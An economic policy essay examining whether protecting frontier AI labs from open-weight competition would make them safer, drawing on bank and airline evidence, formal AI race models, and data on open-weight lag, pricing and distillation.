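Theorists disagree too. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the existing evidence "mixed" and argued that concentration can make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors charges higher interest, which gives its borrowers a stronger incentive to take risky projects, so more of them default. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) replied that lower interest rates also reduce what a bank earns from borrowers who repay, and this income covers its losses on those who don't. When they included both effects, more competition generally made banks safer up to a point and more likely to fail beyond it.

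Boyd and de Nicoló's effect doesn't carry over directly to AI, because it depends on borrowers taking more risk when they are charged more interest. A company that pays more for a chatbot doesn't become more likely to cause a disaster with it. Without that effect, the theoretical case for protection is stronger for AI labs than for banks. But there is another reason to expect a U-shape in AI, since a lab with no competitors can keep its customers after an accident. Protection could then help when competition had nearly wiped out profits and do harm when customers already had few alternatives. Evidence from banks can't show which of these situations the frontier labs are in.

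Failure rates are also an imperfect measure of caution. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model of the charter value hypothesis in which stronger competition thins banks' margins. The banks choose safer loans because they have less room for error, but they still fail more often because they have less profit to absorb losses. An AI lab under competitive pressure could similarly become more careful and still have less money to deal with an emergency.

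*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability. *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) repeated the analysis, added 35 studies and concluded that the average effect was too small to matter economically. The average would be near zero if competition made some banks safer and others riskier, so this result doesn't show that competition never matters. But it is evidence against a general rule that protected firms are safer. The studies by Carlson and Jiang deserve more weight than the average because they come closer to isolating the effect of competition, and both support protection. However, they concern an industry in which a failed firm usually loses everything.

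### Airlines

An air crash is closer than a bank failure to the kind of accident people fear from AI. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether less profitable airlines had more accidents. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyse alone, at about one per airline every six years, so Rose counted every event that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Airlines averaged about 1.3 such events a year each.

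Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, because an accident can itself reduce profits in the year it happens. Rose controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of international departures, the harsh conditions in Alaska and changes over time. Lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly at small and medium-sized airlines. Rose found the same pattern in less serious "incidents", which were far more common but which airlines reported less reliably.

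Three explanations fit this result. An unprofitable airline may lack the cash for maintenance and training. It may also have little reputation left to protect. Or it may be so close to bankruptcy that its owners have almost nothing to lose from a crash, as in the worked example with very low future profit. The accident figures were too sparse for Rose to separate the effects of different financial measures. The result was concentrated among smaller airlines, which fits the cash explanation best because large companies can usually borrow to get through a bad year.

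A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, the university that announced the results. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal. Neither cash nor the value at stake explains why airlines far below their goal should be safer than those close to it. More plausibly, managers close to a target economise on small things to reach it, perhaps without realising that they are cutting into safety. If so, a lab's attention to its next quarterly result could matter as much as its long-run profit. Labs that sell shares to the public will have more such targets to meet.

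The deregulation of American airlines directly tested the effect of removing protection. Until 1978 a federal board controlled fares and routes, and many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to economise on safety. The Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 afterwards, and passenger deaths from 168 a year to 122. The Cato Institute is a think tank that favours deregulation, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a large loss of safety. The paper's author and the economist William Shughart also looked for a harmful effect on death rates between 1964 and 1986 and found none.

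These averages can't show that competition made flying safer, because aircraft and air traffic control were improving throughout the period. Deregulation might have slowed the improvement without reversing it. The Federal Aviation Administration also set minimum safety standards both before and after deregulation in 1978, so an airline that lost its protected fares still had to inspect its engines. Rose points out that market pressures alone determine safety spending only where an airline would choose to exceed those standards. Frontier labs in the United States have no comparable set of binding technical standards, so a change in their profits could affect safety more than deregulation did.

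Rose's results therefore don't show whether deregulation was a mistake. Lower profits were associated with more accidents at some airlines, but competition reduces safety through profit only if it lowers those airlines' profits and the regulator lets them cut back on safety. The same conditions apply to AI, so open-weight competition that took a small part of a rich lab's margin would be unlikely to have the effect Rose found among smaller airlines.

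### Whether frontier labs are short of cash

The cash argument is weakest for the labs people most often have in mind. Anthropic's available funds are more than 13 times the highest safety budget in the worked example, and Google DeepMind's parent company earns large profits from other businesses. Extra cash alone would probably not lead either lab to spend more on safety.

Their position could change. A lab with purchase commitments as large as Anthropic's could quickly run short of cash if revenue fell or investors lost confidence. It would then resemble the weak airlines in Rose's study, with less cash for safety and less future profit to protect. Protection from open-weight competition would be a kind of insurance against this. Its value depends on whether open-weight models could push a leading lab towards bankruptcy, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast.

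Protection could also worsen the shortage of chips. If customers who would have used open-weight models came to Anthropic instead, each chip that its safety researchers used would cost it more in lost sales. Suppose, in the worked example, that protection raises future profit by half, with L still at 1, and also makes each unit of safety work 50 per cent more expensive. The higher cost exactly cancels the stronger motive, so the lab does as much safety work as before, but its spending rises from $6.9 billion to $10.4 billion.

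## Whether fewer competing labs means a slower and safer race

The argument from profit considers how an accident would harm a single lab, but a lab's safety decisions also depend on its rivals. If the first company to build a far more powerful AI would earn much more than the second, a lab may skip three months of safety tests to avoid finishing second, even though an accident would ruin it. Protection could help by leaving fewer labs in the race. Most economists who have modelled this recently find that extra labs make the race faster and more dangerous, but they disagree about how much, and in one model two competitors can be worse than ten.

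### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first made the argument in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. The winner gets 1 if its AI is safe, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

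Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80 per cent.

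Extra teams matter because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. If each team draws its capability at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams are most dangerous when risk-taking matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another.

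In this version of the model, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so removing the weakest of five teams would change nothing. A policy that reduces the number of competitors helps only if it removes the runner-up, which could make the leader much more careful.

### Why labs race when they would rather nobody did

The more recent models include the danger that racing poses to the racers themselves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival.

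If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, because a firm that moves faster takes some of its rivals' chance of winning while everyone shares the added danger. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, AGI becomes so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. In the announcement of the paper by the university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

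Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to a lab, doom is worth −100, and AGI carries a 15 per cent chance of doom whoever builds it. Building AGI is worth −6.5 on average, so the lab would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −15 and entering with an even chance of winning is worth −10.75, so the lab enters.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stark version of this conclusion, that a bigger catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. This would undermine the profit argument for protection, because a lab with more to lose would race just as fast. But the loss cancels out only if a lab's own decision has no effect on the shared risk. In the example above, a lab that could halve the chance of catastrophe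 by winning would have a reason to care how bad the catastrophe would be.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, richer firms lower the risk of doom given that somebody reaches AGI, and above it they raise that risk. Shielding can make the protected labs richer. If there are few firms, they might use the money to make AGI safer as well as to reach it sooner, but if there are many, they would reach it sooner and it would be more dangerous.

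Dziuda drew a similar policy conclusion, suggesting that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so they have room to pursue both safety and new capabilities. This is close to a case for protection, but only for protection that removes firms that might reach AGI first. Dziuda also saw merit in adding a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

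### What each additional lab adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effect of each additional lab. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. In the range Gan studies, faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's future profit, because it leaves less time to learn how to make advanced models safe.

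At the end of the period, every surviving lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. κ (kappa) measures how much timing matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

How fast the labs will go depends on whether it is worthwhile for one of them to slow down enough to arrive a month later. If every lab did so, the industry would avoid a hazard of V. Hazard is cumulative risk, measured so that a total of H leaves a survival probability of e^−H. With N equal labs, each is responsible for 1/N of the hazard, so one lab's delay avoids only V/N.

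Delay hurts the lab in two ways. Its profits arrive a month later, which reduces their present value by the monthly discount rate, r. The lab also becomes less likely to win the prize. When all the labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ(N − 1)/N². This reduces the lab's expected payoff, Π/N + B, by κ(N − 1)Π/N². As a proportion of that payoff, the loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

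The lab accepts the delay only if the hazard avoided is at least as large as the two costs together:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Both terms grow with the number of labs, because each lab takes account of a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals it could beat to the prize. A rule that bound every lab equally would have a hurdle of only r, because the labs would together bear all the hazard and a shared delay would not change their odds of winning.

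With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Most of it comes from the contest for the prize. The table shows how the result changes with the number of labs when Π is fixed at three times B.

| | Racing hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
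| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that three labs would devote half their computing power to capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so the three-lab row is mostly an input. The other rows depend on how quickly V rises with research, which nobody has measured. The payoff also leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff, which helps explain why four labs would serve no customers.

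Gan fixes safety's share of computing power, so the model can't show whether fewer labs would choose to spend more on safety. But it illustrates how the safety share of research and development can fall without anyone cutting safety. Safety gets 31 per cent of research computing with two labs, 9 per cent with three and 5 per cent with four. Labs learn about safety at the same monthly rate in the two-lab and three-lab races, but the two-lab race lasts 54 per cent longer, so its labs know more by the end.

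When Gan instead raises every lab's safety allocation to 25 per cent, three racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, but the faster research offsets some of the benefit of the extra safety work.

A careful lab can't do much alone in this model. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments, because firms in their model also slow down when a rival shows credible restraint. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may speed up when one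 lab slows slightly.

### Why two competitors could be worse than ten

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors, although Polborn also helped develop the AGI model with a critical number of firms. In its model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. A looser choice makes the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but the loosest choice any developer makes determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be fairly careful. Adding a second creates the danger, and adding more can then reduce it.

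Polborn's condition for a stable level of restraint shows why. Let v be the value of winning, compared with a loss of 1 from a catastrophe. The pressure on each player to loosen its restraints is proportional to

(N − 1)v / (N(N + v)).

If the value of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, this pressure is 0.024 with two players, 0.022 with three and 0.018 with four. It falls because, with more players, one player's small gain in strength rarely changes who wins. But if the value of winning is three times the harm from a catastrophe, the pressure rises from 0.30 with two players to 0.33 with three before it starts to fall.

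The disagreement with Gan comes mainly from how the models assign risk. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restraints beyond everyone else's causes the whole increase in danger, however many players there are, so extra rivals don't make the danger easier to ignore. In Gan's main version, a lab in a larger industry is responsible for a smaller fraction of the hazard. Gan also tries a version in which each lab's research carries the same hazard regardless of how many other labs there are. In that version the hurdle is 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 per cent with three and 8.0 per cent with four, so it no longer rises with every added lab. Total risk still does in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because each lab adds its own dangerous research.

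Whether a fourth lab is dangerous therefore depends partly on how a catastrophe would happen. If it would come from whichever model goes furthest beyond safe limits, a new lab that goes no further than the existing ones adds little risk. If each lab's research could independently cause a catastrophe, a new lab adds risk even if it is no more reckless than the others.

Polborn also finds that all players end up with the same level of restraint, and that the most reckless player, the one that most wants to win relative to its fear of a catastrophe, determines which levels are stable. Removing a more cautious competitor would leave that player's preferences unchanged and, if the prize is small, could make it more aggressive.

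### Whether labs can agree to stop

Labs can also make the race safer by stopping before the technology becomes too dangerous. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was willing to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that it would be "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why stopping together is so hard.

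In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end all profit, and the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops first keeps earning from what it has built, though its rival may take some of that income by continuing.

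If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology ends up somewhere between two levels. The lower level is where a monopolist would stop. The upper level is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. Such a firm overestimates the benefit of continuing because it expects to pull ahead. Once even a firm with this belief would rather stop, either firm can safely stop first, knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

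In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms share profits according to the gap between their technologies. With the values from one figure, the monopolist's limit is about 1.9 on the paper's technology scale and the upper limit is about 3.5. Both limits would be about 1.0 if profits didn't depend on the firms' relative positions. The same formula gives an upper limit of 3.9 for three equal firms and 4.1 for four. Each additional rival therefore raises the upper limit by less than the one before, unlike in Gan's table, where the third lab more than quadruples the share of computing power that goes to capability research.

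More danger also makes these firms stop earlier, unlike those in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because here one firm's decision to stop can make its rival stop too, which ends the risk. A lab has much more reason to care about a shared catastrophe if it can influence its rivals than if it expects them to continue whatever it does.

This influence weakens when labs can't see what their rivals are doing. Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. During that time, the firm that stopped loses business and remains exposed to the danger. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces it, λ the disaster rate and r the discount rate. In the simplest case that Fudenberg and Koh study, news must arrive at a rate of at least

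rα / (λ − α + β)

to prevent the firms from settling into a race that never ends. With their example values, this means an average delay of no more than 15 units of time. When news arrives faster, both firms stop eventually, though each may go somewhat too far while it waits for the other to stop first.

Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is very low, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster monitoring can make this worse, because a firm may be tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With slow monitoring, the two can still stop together at the outset. With moderately faster monitoring, they race until disaster occurs, and with much faster monitoring, they can cooperate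 again.

Protecting a market doesn't remove this problem. A ban on selling Chinese models in the United States might reduce a Chinese lab's revenue, but American labs would still have to guess whether that lab had stopped developing models. They might even know less about its progress if it stopped publishing its weights.

### Releasing a model too early or too late

A race can also affect when a lab releases a model it has already built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can either release in the first period or test privately and decide in the second whether to release. Releasing shows whether the product is safe but risks harm and legal liability. If a firm releases first and its product proves safe, its first-mover advantage is that it keeps more than half the market even after its rival enters.

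Suppose each firm's model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns a profit of 1 per period, an unsafe one costs the firm 4.7, and testing finds every flaw. Early release loses 0.14 on average in the first period, so two firms acting together would wait. But if both models are safe, the firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market later. The table shows the average value of that advantage when both periods count equally.

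| Market share the first firm keeps | Chance that both models are safe | Average gain from releasing first | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 64% | 0.064 | Both wait |
| 70% | 64% | 0.128 | Both wait or both release early |
| 70% | 76% | 0.152 | Both release early |

In the middle row, a firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait. If it expected its rival to release early, it would do the same, because the two would share the first-period loss and each would lose only 0.07. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. In the last row, the firms' technologies are more alike, so if one is safe, the other probably is too. Each firm is more likely to face a safe competitor later and gains more by getting ahead of it now.

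Similarity can also cause delay. If private testing is unreliable and the two technologies share most of their flaws, a firm can learn a lot from its rival's release, so each may hope the other will go first. Choi and colleagues find that competing firms can then release less in the first period than would maximise their joint profit. For a given first-mover advantage, as the risk rises, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, until the danger is so great that nobody would release early in any case.

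Delay that costs the industry money may still benefit the public. Choi and colleagues show that when an accident would do enough harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm releases early. Even a monopolist releases too soon if the ratio of an accident's total harm to the firm's liability exceeds the ratio of a safe product's total benefit to the firm's profit. For example, it takes too much risk if society's loss would be ten times its liability and a safe product's total benefit only four times its profit. Removing rivals would therefore eliminate the race without making the remaining firm pay for the harm it causes.

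### How people behave in a simple race

All these results assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 338 participants online and asked pairs to act as companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development simultaneously. Safe moved a participant forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the round, whatever the other participant did.

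The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, which gave nine rounds on average. The participant who had gone further won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything from the task. This risk rose with the number of times the winner had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

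Participants often chose Unsafe even in the group with the highest maximum risk, 90 per cent, where the stakes gave them a strong reason for restraint. In a nine-round race, two people who always chose Safe would earn about 59 units each. If they always chose Unsafe at that risk level, they would keep only about 7 each on average.

The data supported neither of the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Among participants who had just played Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when their opponent had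 played Unsafe.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. But this result only just reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis controlled for each person's first-round choice. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate had the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns don't establish what caused a participant's next choice.

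The experiment supports the idea that one competitor's risk-taking can spread to another. But every race had two participants, so the experiment can't show whether three would behave worse. The danger also fell only on the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too. Unlike someone playing a short game online, a company's managers have colleagues, regulators and months to think.

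### Which assumptions decide the result

The models' clearest shared result is that a lab with no rival would go more slowly than competing labs. Their results differ when an industry shrinks from four labs to three, which is closer to what a government might bring about. Gan predicts a large slowdown, while in Polborn's model the danger can grow.

Every version of the argument assumes that being ahead brings a reward that a cautious lab would lose. If customers could easily switch to a better model a few months later, releasing first would be worth less, and an extra competitor would have less effect on speed. Gan finds that even separate labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. The number of labs is therefore a poor measure of racing pressure unless we also know how much they gain by leading.

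The effect of removing a lab also depends on what happens to its resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries with the same total resources, so each firm is larger when there are fewer of them. In Gan's model, each lab has its own computing power, which disappears if the lab is removed. If the government closed an American lab, its rivals would probably buy or rent its chips. If it barred a Chinese developer from the American market, the chips would remain in China and the developer could keep training models.

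In most of the models, labs are equals with a real chance of winning, so an open-weight developer that stays six months behind the leaders may not count towards N.

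## How an open-weight follower differs from another frontier lab

Restricting open-weight models would mainly remove developers that follow some months behind, leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to race one another, so the number of frontier labs might stay the same. Followers affect the race by changing what the leaders earn. They take away the profit on older models, so a lab has to keep advancing to earn anything. But they also shorten the time during which a new model is profitable, so a lab gains less by advancing.

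### How far behind and how much cheaper

The follower lag is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Researchers estimate it by finding the first closed model that did as well as a new open one and counting the time between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made such an estimate for cyber capabilities in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

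The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI cautioned that these results can't be used to predict whether open models will match the much larger jumps that two closed models made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and put Z.ai's next model at the upper end of AISI's range.

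Estimates of the general lag are mostly a little shorter. Epoch AI found in May that it had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on an index of overall capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag drops with each major open release and then grows by a day every day until the next one.

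In June, Doubleword's company blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend on one benchmark and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. Doubleword warned against relying on a single benchmark, and Raschka's figure for the gap on that day was three months.

Customers may also find open models further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. The leading labs also have stronger models that they haven't released. And a month's lag can represent more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

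The price gap depends on which closed model a customer would otherwise buy. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens its top model reads and $40 per million it writes, after a 20 per cent cut in November. Moonshot charges a quarter as much for K3.1 Pro, at $2 and $10. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) points out that Moonshot's model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

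Models can differ more in cost per task than in list price, because some use more tokens than others. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Discounts this large may not last. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices in August, the first time an open model's list price had risen.

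A cheap follower threatens a lab's revenue only if customers can do paid work with it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, did no economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. The labs have therefore faced serious competition from followers only since about the summer of 2026.

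### Whether a follower could win

A developer can be a few months behind and still be in the race. In Gan's model, which awards the prize by arrival date and some luck, a lab that arrived six months after three tied leaders would still win 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for each leader. The reason for the lag matters more. A developer that does its own research but has fewer chips could overtake the leaders with a breakthrough, so they have to treat it as a rival. Learning mainly by copying the leaders' released models doesn't give a developer that chance.

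This difference changes how much a lab loses by delaying a release for safety tests. Suppose a lab holds back a finished model for two months of tests. A closed rival can use those two months to get ahead. A pure copier can't start until the model comes out, so its copy also arrives two months later. The lab loses two months of sales, but its lead over the copier lasts as long as it would have without the delay. A copier therefore puts much less pressure on a lab to skip tests than an equally capable rival does. Real followers do some of their own research and some copying, so the pressure they create falls in between.

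A follower may also stop publishing its weights if it catches up. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate that the immediate benefits of giving a model away covered less than half the cost. They estimated that the rest of the benefit came later, when the company improved its next model using what it had learned from outside developers who adapted the first. They also cite evidence that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the frontier. Alibaba already sells some of its Qwen models only through its own service while publishing the weights of others.

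An open-weight follower could take the lead and then keep its next model closed, and K3.1 Pro came close enough to the frontier to make this a practical concern. Willison reports that it scored 55 on one index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of other leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all scored 53. Moonshot published the weights anyway. If Moonshot or another follower did take the lead and close its next model, the race would have one more full competitor. Protection that prevented this would reduce the number of labs at the front after all.

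### How distillation helps a follower keep up

A lab that builds a new frontier model pays for failed experiments, expert-written examples and training by trial and error. The finished model's answers reflect much of what the lab learned, so a follower can avoid much of this cost by distilling the model, which means training its own model on those answers. The follower still pays for the answers and the training, but some of the leader's spending benefits a cheaper competitor.

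In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, since the official's view supports tougher measures against China and the developers would like credit for their own research.

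Kimi K3's uneven abilities offer some independent evidence of distillation. Mowshowitz judged the model "somewhat distilled". He thought Moonshot was closer to the leaders in post-training, which shapes how a model responds, than in pre-training, the earlier and costlier stage when it learns from vast amounts of text. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this weakness. A distilled model can copy only what appears in the original model's outputs, and closed labs block many requests for working cyberattacks.

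But K3 could have the same strengths and weaknesses if Moonshot had tuned it for popular benchmarks or lacked the chips for more pre-training. Moonshot probably used some distillation, but the evidence doesn't show that distillation accounts for most of K3's performance. Cutting off access to the leading models' answers would lengthen the follower lag considerably if it does, but would hardly change the lag if most of the performance comes from Moonshot's own research.

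Distillation also gives labs a commercial reason to do things that look like safety work. A lab that checks customers' identities and watches for suspicious bulk queries makes its model harder to misuse and harder to copy. Hedlin proposes instead that closed labs sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers. The labs would then earn something from their followers, and customers would still get a cheaper alternative.

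### What a follower does to the reward for a better model

A simple pricing model shows how a follower affects a lab's incentive to advance. It assumes one closed lab, identical customers and almost no cost to run an AI model. Customers can use the best open-weight model for free, so they will pay the lab only for the extra value of its own. Suppose the lab's current model is worth $14 a day to each customer and its next one would be worth $20. The table shows what the lab can charge.

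| Value of the best free model | Daily price of the current model | Daily price of the next model | Reward for upgrading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No free model | $14 | $20 | $6 |
| $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |
| $16 | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A free model worth $10 costs the lab $10 a day per customer whether or not the lab upgrades, so the reward for upgrading stays at $6. Once the free model is better than the lab's current one, the current model earns nothing, so further improvement in the free model reduces only what the lab's next model would earn. In this economic model, followers therefore either leave the reward for upgrading unchanged or reduce it.

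If a follower always stays L months behind a leader that gains g points of capability a month, the leader is gL points ahead. Epoch AI's averages of 8 points and four months imply a pace of about two points a month. If the leader doubled its pace and the follower stayed four months behind, the lead would grow from 8 points to 16. With a lag of seven months, doubling the pace would add 14 points instead of 8, so a longer lag makes speed more rewarding. But if the leader stopped, a follower four months behind would catch up in four months, and the lab would have no lead left to charge for.

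Being unable to charge for its current model matters more to a lab that has bills to pay. Suppose the lab has committed to costs of $3 a day per customer. With no free model, it can keep selling its current model for $14 and develop the next one slowly. With a free model worth $16, it can't charge for its current model and goes bankrupt unless it upgrades. The reward for upgrading has fallen from $6 to $4, but managers who would have preferred a slower pace can no longer choose it. This is a practical concern for Anthropic, which has $895 billion of future purchases to pay for. The pressure to upgrade disappears if the free model becomes so good that even the upgrade can't cover the lab's costs.

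Profit may also be a poor predictor of how companies and governments behave. AI founders tend to be unusually confident of success, so thinner margins may take a long time to discourage them, and meanwhile they may speed up to stay ahead. Governments have strategic motives too, and one that thought its country was hopelessly behind might start spending heavily once an open-weight model brought its researchers close to the frontier. Published weights also help other companies train their own models, which could bring more competitors into the race.

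Tunguz (2026) believes that followers speed up the whole market, with closed labs repeatedly pulling ahead and open ones catching up. His examples include OpenAI halving the cost of running its models and Moonshot introducing a more efficient design. Both make existing capabilities cheaper, as price competition should, so they are better evidence of price competition than of followers making the leaders build more dangerous models sooner.

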